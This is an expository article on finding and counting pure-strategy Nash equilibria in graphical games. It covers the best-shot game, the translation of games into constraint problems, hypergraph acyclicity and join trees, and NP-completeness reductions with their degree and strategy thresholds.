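# Finding and counting pure-strategy Nash equilibria in graphical games

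## What is a pure equilibrium in a game on a network?

Game theory studies situations in which each player's result depends on the others' choices as well as their own. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. In a graphical game, many players are connected by a network, and each player's result depends only on their own choice and those of a few others. For example, a shopkeeper's takings depend on the prices in nearby shops, not on those of every shop in the country. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists have studied the simplest kind of equilibrium in these games, the pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. They ask whether a given game has one, how to find it and how many there are. The answers depend heavily on the shape of the network.

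### Players, profiles and best responses

A game has n *players*. Each player has a finite list of *strategies* to choose from, and α is the length of the longest list. A *profile* consists of one strategy for each player. Each player has a numerical *payoff* for every profile and prefers higher payoffs. All players choose once, at the same time, knowing everyone's options and payoffs.

Now hold everyone else's choices fixed and look at a single player. A *best response* is a strategy that gives this player the highest payoff against those fixed choices. There is always at least one, since the list of strategies is finite, and there may be several if payoffs tie. A *pure-strategy Nash equilibrium*, or pure equilibrium for short, is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best response to the rest. Write s for the profile, sᵢ for the strategy of player i in it, s₋ᵢ for everybody else's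 strategies and uᵢ for player i's payoff. Then s is a pure equilibrium when

uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every player i and every strategy t open to i.

The definition uses ≥ rather than >, so a profile can be an equilibrium even if some player could switch actions and get the same payoff. In the extreme case where every player's payoff is constant, every profile is an equilibrium.

At the other extreme, some games have no pure equilibrium. In *matching pennies*, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails. The first wins a penny from the second if the coins match, and the second wins a penny from the first if they differ. None of the four profiles is a pure equilibrium, because the losing player would have won by turning their own coin over. If the players may randomise, they are in equilibrium when each tosses a fair coin, since neither can then improve their average result by playing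 differently. Nash proved in 1951 that every finite game has an equilibrium when players may randomise, called a *mixed* equilibrium. Pure equilibria have no such guarantee, so we have to check whether a given game has one.

A *coordination game* has more than one pure equilibrium. Suppose two drivers each choose the left or the right side of a road. Both get 2 if both choose left, 1 if both choose right, and 0 if they choose different sides. Left-left and right-right are both pure equilibria, since a driver who switches alone gets 0. Both drivers would be better off moving together from right to left, but the definition only considers changes by one player at a time, so an equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

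Jiang and Safari (2010), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, give two reasons to study pure equilibria even though a mixed equilibrium always exists. A pure equilibrium does not require anyone to randomise, which makes it easier to justify as a prediction, and its discrete nature can make it easier to analyse. However, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello (2005), in *Pure Nash Equilibria*, remark that although pure strategies are the simpler concept, the associated computational problems appear to be harder.

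### Putting the game on a network

The direct way to write down a game is a table that lists every player's payoff for every strategy profile. With n players and α strategies each, there are αⁿ profiles, so the table holds n·αⁿ numbers. If each player has two strategies, the table holds 8 numbers for two drivers, 20 × 2²⁰ = 20,971,520 for twenty players, and about 10³² for a hundred players.

Kearns, Littman and Singh (2001), in *Graphical Models for Game Theory*, proposed a shorter description for games in which most players do not affect each other directly. A *graphical game* has a network whose vertices are the players, and a payoff table for each player with one entry for each combination of choices by that player and their neighbours. Their examples include salespeople who compete with colleagues in adjoining regions, and machines on a computer network that share load with the machines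 they connect to.

Let Δ be the largest number of others on whom any one player's payoff depends. Each table then has at most α^(Δ+1) entries, the extra one in the exponent being the player's own choice, and the whole game takes at most n·α^(Δ+1) numbers. With n = 20, α = 2 and Δ = 3 this comes to 20 × 2⁴ = 320, in place of nearly 21 million. With a hundred players and the same Δ it is 1,600. (Kearns and colleagues count a player among their own neighbours, so their exponent k is Δ + 1.)

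Any game can be described this way, because it fits on the network that joins every player to every other. On that network Δ is n − 1 and there is no saving. Even one player with many neighbours can remove most of the saving. If one player depends on nineteen others, that player's table alone has 2²⁰ entries, even if each of the nineteen depends only on that player.

Influence can run one way, as when a small firm's payoff depends on a large rival but the rival's payoff does not depend on the small firm. The network therefore has arrows, or *arcs*, and an arc from j to i means that i's payoff depends on j. In the example, the arc goes from the large firm to the small one. Jiang and Safari also draw arcs this way. Lampis and Lu (2026), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited*, draw them in the opposite direction, so their out-degree is the in-degree here. The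 maximum *in-degree*, Δ, is the largest number of arcs that arrive at any player. Where influence is mutual, an undirected edge stands for a pair of opposite arcs.

Each player forms a group with everyone their payoff depends on. These overlapping groups make up a hypergraph, and they matter more for the computation than the individual arcs do.

### The best-shot game

The example throughout is a game in which several towns each decide whether to pay for a fire brigade. A town gets a benefit of 1 if it or any neighbouring town has a brigade, and further brigades add no benefit. A brigade costs c, where 0 < c < 1. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2010), in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*, use a version of this game and trace its name to a 1983 paper by Hirshleifer that did not involve a network.

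Take four players in a row, A-B-C-D, where each depends on the players directly beside them. B's payoff table has eight entries:

| Neighbours of B who provide | B provides | B does not provide |
|---|---|---|
| neither A nor C | 1 − c | 0 |
| A only | 1 − c | 1 |
| C only | 1 − c | 1 |
| both A and C | 1 − c | 1 |

Since 1 − c lies between 0 and 1, B's only best response is to provide in the first row and to do nothing in the other three. On every network, each player's best response is likewise to provide if no neighbour does and to do nothing otherwise. The four tables on the path have 4, 8, 8 and 4 entries, 24 in all, compared with 64 in the full table.

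Three of the 16 profiles are pure equilibria, those in which the providers are {A,C}, {A,D} or {B,D}. In each, no provider has a providing neighbour, and every other player has one. No other profile is an equilibrium. If nobody provides, every player would rather provide. If only one player provides, someone at distance two or more is unprotected and would rather provide. If three or four players provide, at least two of them are adjacent, and either one could save the cost c by stopping. The same is true when the providers are {A,B}, {B,C} or {C,D}.

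An *independent set* is a set of vertices no two of which are adjacent, and it is *maximal* if no other vertex can be added without breaking that condition. In the best-shot game, the providers in a pure equilibrium must form an independent set, because a provider with a providing neighbour would do better to stop. The set must also be maximal, because a player who neither provides nor has a providing neighbour would do better to start. Conversely, if the providers form a maximal independent set, no player gains by changing, so the pure equilibria correspond exactly to the maximal independent sets of the network. Bramoullé and Kranton proved a related theorem for a model in which players may contribute any amount. As *Mapping Game Theory to Quantum Systems* (2025) restates it, a profile in which some players specialise in contributing and the rest contribute nothing is an equilibrium exactly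 when the contributors form a maximal independent set.

A maximal set of providers is not necessarily the largest one. Dall'Asta and colleagues point out that a star, with one centre and many spokes, has exactly two equilibria, one in which only the centre provides and one in which only the spokes do, all of them. With nineteen spokes, the total cost is c in the first and 19c in the second.

Although each player responds only to neighbours, the equilibrium condition links the choices of distant players. On the path, if A does not provide, B must, because A has no other neighbour. Then C must not provide, so D, whose only neighbour is C, must. In this case A's choice determines D's, even though they are three steps apart and neither appears in the other's payoff table. If A does provide, B must not, but either C or D may provide, so D's choice is not determined. Algorithms for these games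 have to track this propagation, which is also why small tables alone do not make a game easy.

### Deciding, finding, listing and counting

Given a graphical game, one can decide whether it has a pure equilibrium, find one, find all of them, or count them. The best-shot game shows how these tasks differ. Deciding is trivial because an equilibrium always exists. Gilboa and Nisan (2022), in *Complexity of Public Goods Games on Graphs*, credit the proof that one exists on every graph to earlier work. Finding one takes a single pass through the players, in any order, in which each player provides unless a neighbour already does. On the path, the order A, B, C, D produces {A,C}, and starting with B produces {B,D}.

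A list of all the equilibria may be enormous. If a hundred players form fifty separate pairs of neighbours, and exactly one player in each pair provides, the game has 2⁵⁰ equilibria, about 10¹⁵, even though each player's table has only four entries. No method can write out such a list quickly, so a listing algorithm's running time should be measured against the length of its output as well as its input. *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* suggests computing a compact description instead, from which the equilibria can be read off when needed.

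The number of equilibria is hard to guess from the look of a network. Dall'Asta and colleagues generated a random network of 20 players with four links each and found 128 equilibria. Two of them have 4 providers, 25 have 5, 58 have 6, 42 have 7, and one has 8. A second network, also with 20 players and an average of four links but with the links spread unevenly, has 48 equilibria, with 4 to 12 providers. Other networks from the same random procedures had completely different distributions. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (2021) notes that one can find all the equilibria of a particular network by enumerating its maximal independent sets directly. This is faster than checking all 2²⁰ profiles, roughly a million, which Dall'Asta and colleagues had mistakenly described as the only way.

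### What "hard" means

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the running time grows with the length of the input. A problem is in *P* if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, that is, in time bounded by a fixed power of that length. If the input is the full table, finding a pure equilibrium is in *P*, because there are no more profiles than numbers in the table and an algorithm can try them all. In the example with 20 players, the graphical description shrinks the input from 21 million numbers to 320, but there are still 1,048,576 profiles to try. The same exhaustive search is now exponential in the length of the input. An algorithm can still spend α^(Δ+1) steps on each player and run in polynomial time, because the tables are already that long.

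A problem is in *NP* if every yes answer comes with evidence that one can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium is in NP because one can check a proposed equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with the payoffs from that player's other strategies. With 20 players and two strategies each, that takes 20 comparisons. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Gottlob and colleagues proved that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-complete. Almost everyone in the field believes that NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithms (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the complexity theorist Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96%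 in late November.

A counting problem is *#P-hard* (pronounced "sharp P hard") if it is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a logical formula, which are the ways of setting its variables to true or false that make the formula true. Counting can be #P-hard even when finding a single solution is easy.

The remaining two terms apply to inputs that are large but simple in some respect, which a number k, the *parameter*, measures. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some algorithm solves it in time f(k) times a polynomial in the input size, where f may grow arbitrarily fast but the polynomial does not change with k. Such an algorithm can be much faster than one whose exponent grows with k. With input size n = 1,000 and k = 10, a running time of 2ᵏ·n is about a million steps, while nᵏ is 10³⁰. *W[1]-hardness* is the standard evidence that a problem is not fixed-parameter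 tractable. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as finding k vertices in a network that are all joined to each other, and nobody knows a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm for that task.

Many papers on running times also relied on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a formula built from clauses of at most three variables, needs time exponential in the number n of variables. In October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it with a subexponential algorithm that also counts the solutions. OpenAI announced a refutation the same month. Little has changed in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. But lower bounds that depend on the hypothesis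 are no longer justified. Proofs of NP-completeness and W[1]-hardness do not use it, but it is no longer a reason to believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable.

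## How does a hypergraph describe the equilibria?

A *hypergraph* is like an ordinary graph, except that its edges, called *hyperedges*, can contain any number of vertices instead of just two. In a graphical game the natural hyperedges are the groups described above, one for each player. Whether a player would rather switch depends only on the choices within that player's group, so a pure equilibrium is a profile that passes n local tests, one per group.

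### From payoff tables to relations

Computer scientists already had a general theory of problems with many local tests, which they call *constraint satisfaction problems*. Such a problem has variables, each with a finite list of possible values, and constraints. Each constraint applies to some of the variables and has a *relation*, which lists the combinations of values those variables may take together. A solution gives every variable a value so that every constraint's variables take a combination in its relation. In Sudoku, for example, the 81 cells are the variables, and there is one constraint for each row, column and box.

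Gottlob and colleagues translate a game into such a problem. Each player becomes a variable whose values are the player's strategies, and each payoff table becomes a relation. For every combination of the other group members' choices, they keep only the rows in which the player's own strategy earns the highest payoff. The remaining rows list the combinations in which that player is best-responding.

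In the best-shot game on the path A-B-C-D, write 1 for a player who provides and 0 for one who does not. The relations are:

| Player | Group | Combinations in which the player is best-responding |
|---|---|---|
| A | A, B | 01, 10 |
| B | A, B, C | 010, 100, 001, 101 |
| C | B, C, D | 010, 100, 001, 101 |
| D | C, D | 01, 10 |

The 24 payoffs have become 12 rows. A solution consists of one row from each relation, chosen so that the rows agree wherever they overlap. For example, the rows 10, 100, 001 and 01 agree, and together they give 1001. The only other solutions are 1010 and 0101, so the three solutions are the same equilibria as before.

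This always works. An assignment of values to the variables is a profile, since it gives each player one strategy. For any profile s and player i, the part of s that concerns i's group is in i's relation exactly when sᵢ earns i the highest payoff against the choices of the rest of the group. Nobody outside the group affects i's payoff, so this is equivalent to uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(t, s₋ᵢ) for every strategy t open to i. Hence s satisfies all n constraints exactly when the inequality holds for every player, which is the definition of a pure equilibrium.

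Unlike many translations between problems, the translation from a game to a constraint problem preserves the number of solutions as well as whether one exists, because the solutions of the constraint problem are exactly the equilibria of the game. A method that counts or lists the solutions of constraint problems will therefore count or list equilibria too. The translation takes little computation, since it only compares entries of payoff tables that are already in the input.

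The relations do not contain the payoffs. In the best-shot game, the relations are the same for every cost c between 0 and 1, so finding the equilibrium that costs the players least requires the payoff tables.

A player's relation has more rows when some of the player's choices are equally good. Gottlob and colleagues illustrate this with five friends who each choose between a film and an opera. Pauline wants to be where Frank is, Robert wants to be where Frank is not, and Mary wants to be where Robert is. Frank's payoff depends on Pauline and Robert. If those two go to the same show, his only best response is to join them, but if they split up, both shows are equally good for him. The four combinations of their choices therefore give his relation six rows. George only cares whether Frank and Pauline are together, and at which show. His own choice never changes his payoff, so his relation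 has all eight possible rows.

The equilibria of this game follow from the relations. Frank goes to either show, Pauline to the same one, and Robert and Mary to the other. Pauline and Robert are then at different shows, so Frank has no reason to move. George can go to either show, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 equilibria.

### Two graphs and a hypergraph

The *dependency hypergraph* of a game has the players as its vertices and each player's group as a hyperedge. It is also the hypergraph of the constraint problem, because each group is the set of variables in one constraint. Daskalakis uses the same hypergraph to build a Markov random field, a kind of probability distribution, instead of a constraint problem.

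Two ordinary graphs describe the same game more simply. The *interaction graph* has an edge between two players if at least one's payoff depends on the other's choice. The *primal graph*, which Lampis and Lu call the co-neighbour graph, has an edge between two players if some hyperedge contains them both. When all influence is mutual, the primal graph is the *square* of the network, meaning that it joins every two players at distance one or two.

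For the path, the interaction graph has edges A-B, B-C and C-D. The hypergraph can be drawn as the four players in a row, with a loop around each of the sets {A,B}, {A,B,C}, {B,C,D} and {C,D}. The two large loops overlap on B and C, and each small loop lies inside a large one. The primal graph adds the edges A-C and B-D to the path, so the only pair without an edge is A and D. The edge A-C comes from B's constraint. If B does not provide, at least one of A and C must, so the choices of A and C restrict each other even though neither player's payoff depends on the other's choice.

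The interaction graph has no arrows, and Gottlob and colleagues explain that directed graphs are of little help here. An equilibrium may require a particular choice from a player even if that player's payoff doesn't depend on anyone. Suppose X always gets the same payoff. D wants to match C, while C wants to match D if X plays 1 and to differ from D if X plays 0. If X plays 0, C and D are playing matching pennies, and one of them always wants to change. So X plays 1 in every equilibrium, even though a directed graph would only have arcs leading away from X. C's relation has no direction, so it restricts X as much as it restricts C.

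The hypergraph still depends on the arrows, because they determine which players belong to each group. The table compares three networks of twenty players, where each player has two strategies.

| Network | Edges in the interaction graph | Hyperedges | Edges in the primal graph | Entries in the largest payoff table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star, centre and spokes influence each other | 19 | one of size 20, nineteen pairs | 190 | 1,048,576 |
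| Star, only the centre influences others | 19 | nineteen pairs, the centre alone | 19 | 4 |
| Everyone influences everyone | 190 | one of size 20 | 190 | 1,048,576 |

The two stars have the same interaction graph, although one has a table with a million entries and the other has only small tables. The first star and the complete network have the same primal graph, since every pair of players shares a hyperedge in both. Only the hypergraph is different in all three rows.

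The best-shot game on the mutual star is easy to solve because every spoke must do the opposite of the centre, even though the primal graph connects every pair of players. The centre's relation has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 rows, and the spokes' relations rule out all but two of them. Lampis and Lu proved sharp bounds on how much more complicated the primal graph can be than the network it comes from.

On a complete network, exhaustive search takes only polynomial time, because each payoff table has one entry for every strategy profile. The hypergraph reflects this, since its one hyperedge corresponds to a table in which each row is a whole profile. The interaction graph is misleading here because it has every possible edge, which suggests a hard problem.

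### When is a hypergraph acyclic?

The mutual star and the complete network are both easy, and both have *acyclic* hypergraphs, a shared property that isn't visible in their graphs. This notion of acyclicity comes from database theory, where a relation is a table with named columns. To *join* several tables is to collect every full row that agrees with each table on that table's columns. The set of pure equilibria is the join of the players' relations.

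*On the Universal Relation* (Graham, 1979) studies when it is enough to compare tables two at a time. One of its counterexamples has three columns, A, B and C, and translates directly into a game. Players A, B and C each choose 1 or 2. A wants to match B, B wants to match C, and C wants to differ from A. Their relations are {11, 22} on A and B, {11, 22} on B and C, and {12, 21} on C and A. Any two of these relations are consistent with each other. For instance, if all three players choose 1, A and B are both best-responding. But no profile satisfies all three relations, since A = B and B = C imply A = C. The game therefore has no pure equilibrium, but comparing the relations two at a time does not reveal this.

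Graham's elimination procedure tests whether the pattern of overlaps contains this kind of loop. It has two rules:

1. Delete a player who belongs to only one hyperedge.
2. Delete a hyperedge that lies inside another hyperedge.

The hypergraph is acyclic if nothing is left once neither rule can be applied. A player who belongs to only one hyperedge cannot cause a conflict between hyperedges, so that player can be removed. If a hyperedge lies inside a larger one, deleting rows from the larger relation enforces its constraint, so the smaller hyperedge can be removed too. Ullman (2016) credits the rules to Graham and, independently, to Yu and Özsoyoğlu.

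On the path, {A,B} lies inside {A,B,C} and {C,D} lies inside {B,C,D}, so rule 2 deletes both pairs. A and D now belong to one hyperedge each, so rule 1 deletes them, leaving two copies of {B,C}. Rule 2 deletes one copy, and rule 1 then deletes B and C, leaving nothing. In the three-player game above, the hyperedges are {A,B}, {B,C} and {C,A}. Every player belongs to two of them and none lies inside another, so neither rule applies and the hypergraph is cyclic.

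*Hypergraph Acyclicity Revisited* (Brault-Baron, 2014) shows that the order of the deletions does not affect whether the hypergraph disappears. Graham's version of the procedure takes at most on the order of k³n steps for k hyperedges on n vertices, and there is now a test that runs in linear time. Brault-Baron also shows that the procedure gets stuck if and only if, for some set of at least three players, removing everyone else and then deleting every hyperedge contained in another leaves either a ring of pairs or all the sets that omit exactly one of those players. The three-player game fits both descriptions. Four players in a ring, each depending on the two beside them, fit the second, because every three of them form a hyperedge and no hyperedge contains all four.

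Adding a hyperedge can make a cyclic hypergraph acyclic. Suciu (2026) gives the example of the three pairs {x,y}, {y,z} and {z,x}, which are cyclic until one adds {x,y,z}. The same happens in the three-player game if A's payoff table also has a column for C, even if C's choice makes no difference to A. A's hyperedge becomes {A,B,C}, which contains the other two, so the hypergraph is acyclic. The game still has no equilibrium, but A's table now has eight entries instead of four, and each row is a complete profile that one can check against the other two relations. A hyperedge that contains all n players makes any hypergraph acyclic, but its table has αⁿ entries. An acyclic hypergraph therefore indicates an easy game only relative to the size of the tables.

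Some definitions of hypergraph acyclicity exclude this effect. *Beta-acyclicity*, for instance, requires every subset of the hyperedges to be acyclic as well, so Suciu's four hyperedges are not beta-acyclic. Gottlob and colleagues use *alpha-acyclicity*, which is the broadest of the usual definitions and the one Graham's rules test.

### Join trees

Whenever rule 2 of the elimination procedure deletes a hyperedge because it lies inside another, we can link the two original hyperedges, with their full sets of players. If the procedure deletes everything, the links form a *join tree*, which is a tree whose nodes are the original hyperedges and in which the nodes containing any given player form a connected part. Brault-Baron proves that a hypergraph has a join tree exactly when it is acyclic.

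For the path, the procedure links {A,B} to {A,B,C}, {C,D} to {B,C,D}, and then the two large hyperedges to each other. The join tree is

{A,B} – {A,B,C} – {B,C,D} – {C,D}.

B appears in the first three nodes and C in the last three, with no gaps. Two relations that share a player must agree on that player's choice. In a join tree, it is enough for neighbouring nodes to agree, because a player shared by two distant nodes appears in every node between them. The three-player game with no equilibrium has no join tree. Any tree on {A,B}, {B,C} and {C,A} has one of them in the middle, and the two at the ends share a player that the middle one does not contain.

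If the interaction graph is a tree, the dependency hypergraph is acyclic. Suppose first that all influence is mutual, and let ℓ be a *leaf*, a player with a single neighbour p. Its hyperedge {ℓ,p} lies inside the hyperedge of p, so rule 2 deletes it and links the two. Now ℓ belongs only to the hyperedge of p, so rule 1 deletes ℓ. This leaves the hypergraph of the network without ℓ, which is a smaller tree, and the argument repeats until one player is left. Each leaf's hyperedge is linked to that of its neighbour, so the join tree has the same shape as the network. If the influence between ℓ and p runs only one way, the same deletions work, though sometimes in the opposite order.

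The converse is false, as the complete network shows. The game of the five friends is a less extreme counterexample. Its interaction graph contains a triangle, because George's payoff depends on the actions of Frank and Pauline, whose payoffs depend on each other's actions. But Robert's and Pauline's hyperedges lie inside Frank's, and so do George's and Mary's once rule 1 has deleted George and Mary. The hypergraph therefore has a join tree, with Frank's hyperedge in the middle and the other four attached to it. An algorithm that works through such a tree node by node can find an equilibrium, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

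## Why is finding an equilibrium hard in general?

When the dependency hypergraph is cyclic, there is no join tree to work through. No known algorithm is fast on all such games, and there is strong reason to expect that none exists. Graphical games with small payoff tables can encode any logical formula, so that the game has a pure equilibrium exactly when some choice of truth values makes the formula true. A fast algorithm for finding equilibria could therefore be used to decide quickly whether any formula can be made true, and so to solve every problem in NP quickly.

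### The two halves of the proof

The easy half of an NP-completeness proof is showing that the problem is in NP. This holds here because one can check a proposed equilibrium player by player, with at most n(α − 1) payoff comparisons.

The other half shows that the problem is at least as hard as 3-SAT, which is known to be NP-complete. 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true or false to a formula's variables satisfies the formula, meaning that it makes every clause true. A typical clause is "x or y or not z", which is true unless x and y are false and z is true. A *reduction* converts any such formula, in polynomial time, into a game that has a pure equilibrium if and only if the formula can be satisfied. Finding an equilibrium is then hard too, because an algorithm that quickly found one whenever one existed could also be used to decide whether one exists, since its failure would mean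 there is none.

### Two players who settle only on a condition

The reduction needs a way to destroy unwanted equilibria. Matching pennies has no pure equilibrium, so a pair of players who play it under some condition will rule out every profile in which the condition holds. Lampis and Lu call this device a *conditional matching pennies gadget*. Take a player J and add two players, P and Q, who each choose 0 or 1 and whose payoffs depend on J and on each other:

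| J plays | P and Q play | P's payoff | Q's payoff | Who would switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | anything | 1 | 1 | nobody |
| 0 | the same | 1 | 0 | Q |
| 0 | different | 0 | 1 | P |

If J plays 0, either P or Q always gains by switching, so the profile is not an equilibrium. If J plays 1, neither gains by switching, whatever they choose. P's and Q's relations have six rows each and share only the four in which J plays 1.

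J's own payoff does not depend on P or Q, so the gadget gives J no reason to play 1. It removes the original game's equilibria in which J plays 0, and turns each equilibrium in which J plays 1 into four, one for each combination of choices by P and Q. When the aim is to count equilibria, the payoffs can be changed so that, when J plays 1, P and Q each get 1 for playing 1 and 0 for playing 0. Each equilibrium in which J plays 1 then has only one version.

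### From a formula to a game

Given a 3-SAT formula, create these players, each with the strategies 1 (true) and 0 (false):

- one player for each variable, with a payoff that never changes;
- one player for each clause, who depends on the players for the clause's variables and gets 1 for correctly reporting whether their choices make the clause true, and 0 for a wrong report;
- a P and a Q for each clause, attached to the clause player as J.

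If some assignment makes the formula true, the game has an equilibrium in which the variable players choose that assignment and every clause player correctly reports 1. Every P and Q then gets a payoff of 1 whatever they do, and nobody can gain by switching.

Conversely, suppose the game has an equilibrium. Every clause player must be reporting correctly, since a correct report has payoff 1 and a wrong one has payoff 0. Every clause player must also be reporting 1, or the attached pair would not be in equilibrium. So every clause is true, and the variable players' choices satisfy the formula. This holds even though no player is rewarded for satisfying the formula. The variable players are indifferent between their choices, and the clause players are rewarded only for accuracy.

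The game is not much larger than the formula. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses of three variables each gives a game with 100 + 3 × 400 = 1,300 players. Each variable player's payoff table has 2 entries, each clause player's has 16, and each P or Q player's has 8, for a total of 13,000 entries. No player's payoff depends on the actions of more than three others.

### A formula with one clause

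For the formula "x or y or not z", the game has six players, X, Y, Z, C, P and Q, and 64 profiles. If X = 0, Y = 0 and Z = 1, the clause is false and C's only best response is 0. If P and Q both start at 0, Q switches to 1 to differ from P, P switches to 1 to match Q, Q switches back to 0, and P follows, so both are at 0 again. C could stop this cycle by playing 1, but would lose a payoff of 1 because the clause is false.

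Each of the other seven combinations of X, Y and Z makes the clause true. In each case, C plays 1 and P and Q can play any of their four combinations of actions, so the game has 7 × 4 = 28 equilibria.

An unsatisfiable formula gives a game with no pure-strategy equilibrium. The simplest such formula has two clauses, "x" and "not x". Whatever X chooses, one clause is false, so its player reports 0, and one member of the pair attached to that player can always gain by switching.

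### How few neighbours and strategies are enough?

Gottlob and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete even if every player depends on at most three others and the number of strategies is fixed. Their game has three strategies, t, f and u, and no separate pennies players. Variable players and clause players influence each other, so a variable used in many clauses would have many neighbours. To avoid this, the proof starts from formulas in which each variable occurs in at most three clauses, a version of 3-SAT that is still NP-complete.

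In this game, the best responses of the clause players and variable players themselves can form a cycle. If the variable players choose t or f and a clause is false, the clause player's best response is u. The variable players next to that clause player then also do best by playing u. Once they play u, the clause player prefers f, and when no neighbouring clause player plays u, the variable players prefer to return to t or f. Only assignments that satisfy every clause avoid this cycle, and each corresponds to exactly one equilibrium.

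Two strategies per player are also enough to make the problem hard. Schoenebeck and Vadhan (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Concisely Represented Games*, start from a logical circuit, which breaks a formula into steps ("gates") that each compute "and", "or" or "not" from one or two earlier results. Each gate becomes a player who gets a payoff of 1 for computing the right value. For example, "x or y or not z" needs a player for "not z", one for "x or y", and one who combines the two. The player for the last gate, whom they call the judge, plays the role of J, so the whole formula needs only one P and one Q. They state the result for networks of degree 3, but they count each player as one of the influences on their own payoff, so each player depends on at most two others.

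Lampis and Lu restate the theorem for games with two strategies per player on an undirected network where no player has more than three neighbours. The two versions agree because satisfiability stays NP-complete when each gate has at most three inputs and outputs in total. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (2008) also uses this fact. An extra player who copies the last gate's value can act as the judge, with only that gate, P and Q as neighbours. Lampis and Lu point out that the theorem contradicts Thomas and van Leeuwen's 2015 claim of a polynomial-time algorithm for all games with two strategies per player.

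The problem also stays hard if we accept approximate equilibria. All payoffs in Schoenebeck and Vadhan's game are 0 or 1, so a player who can gain by switching strategies can gain 1. So if the circuit cannot be satisfied, the game has no pure-strategy profile in which every player is within ε of a best response, for any ε below 1.

Fischer, Holzer and Katzenbeisser (2006), in *The Influence of Neighbourhood and Choice on the Complexity of Finding Pure Nash Equilibria*, showed that the problem is still NP-complete with only two strategies, two payoff values and two neighbours (players it depends on) per player, and that this is the exact limit. Instead of using the pennies pair, they send the circuit's output back to its start. Their circuits apply "not" only to variables, and a *literal player* supplies each variable or its negation to the gates. If the output player plays true, a literal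 player's best response is the correct value. If the output player plays false, its best response is "true".

Suppose the output player plays false in an equilibrium. Then every literal player plays true, so every "and" and every "or" gives true, and the output player would rather play true, which contradicts the equilibrium. So the output player plays true in every equilibrium, which makes the literal players supply correct values, and the assignment satisfies the circuit. The output player depends on only two others but influences every literal player, so this theorem, unlike the undirected one, does not limit how many players one player can affect.

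The problem becomes easy if any of the three numbers is reduced to one. With one strategy or one payoff value, every profile is an equilibrium. With at most one neighbour per player, Fischer and colleagues give a polynomial-time method. Each connected part of the network then contains at most one directed cycle. Only the cycle needs testing, because each player outside it can choose a best response once the player they depend on has chosen. The method fixes a strategy for one player in the cycle and goes round in the direction of influence, recording which strategies could be best responses at each step. If the starting strategy is among those recorded on the return, the cycle has an equilibrium. Otherwise the method tries the next starting strategy. Matching pennies is a two-player cycle that fails this test from both starting strategies, so it has no equilibrium.

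Brandt, Fischer and Holzer proved in *Equilibria of Graphical Games with Symmetries* that finding a pure-strategy equilibrium remains NP-hard under each of four kinds of symmetry in how a player's payoff depends on the neighbours' actions. The best-shot game has such a symmetry, since a town cares only whether any neighbour has a brigade, not which one. That game always has an equilibrium because of its particular payoffs, not because of the symmetry.

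### Twenty-seven strategies or twenty-eight

A result from October 2026 seems at first to make the number of strategies decisive. Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding the Worst*, study games on undirected networks in which every player has exactly m strategies and

m ≥ e(Δ² + 1),

where e ≈ 2.718 and Δ is the maximum degree. For these games, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes polynomial time for every fixed m up to 27 and is NP-complete for every fixed m from 28 on.

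The threshold comes from the degree condition, which limits the networks that can occur for a given m:

| Strategies per player | Largest degree allowed | What the network can look like |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 5 | 0 | isolated players |
| 6 to 13 | 1 | separate pairs and isolated players |
| 14 to 27 | 2 | paths, cycles and isolated players |
| 28 to 46 | 3 | any network of degree at most 3 |

Degree 3 requires m ≥ 10e ≈ 27.18, so it is first possible at m = 28. Below that, every connected part of the network is at most a path or a cycle, and an algorithm can move along it while remembering only the choices of the last two players. From m = 28 on, the class includes the networks in Gottlob and colleagues' proof. Their games have only three strategies per player, but copying strategies can raise that number to m. For m = 28, we can replace t with ten identical copies and f and u with nine each.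 Each copy gives the same payoffs as the original, so the new game has an equilibrium exactly when the old one does.

The condition comes from Ahunbay and colleagues' work on a requirement weaker than pure equilibrium, that no player chooses a strategy strictly worse than all the others. If everyone chooses at random, each player violates it with probability at most 1/m. Whether one player does so is independent of what happens to players more than two steps away, and at most Δ² others are within two steps. The *Lovász Local Lemma*, a theorem about many unlikely and mostly independent events, then guarantees a profile without violations if e · (1/m) · (Δ² + 1) ≤ 1, which is the condition above. With 28 or more strategies, these games therefore always have a profile that meets the weaker requirement, and a randomised algorithm finds one in polynomial time, but deciding whether a pure equilibrium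 exists is NP-complete. Little about games in general follows from the number 28. With two strategies, no game meets the condition, and Schoenebeck and Vadhan's games are already hard.

### Why few neighbours do not help

On undirected networks, the problem is easy at degree 2 and hard at degree 3, but degree alone does not explain the difference. A game on a tree has an acyclic hypergraph, so it is easy relative to the size of its tables, even when players have three or more neighbours. Gottlob and colleagues note that the network in their proof contains cycles.

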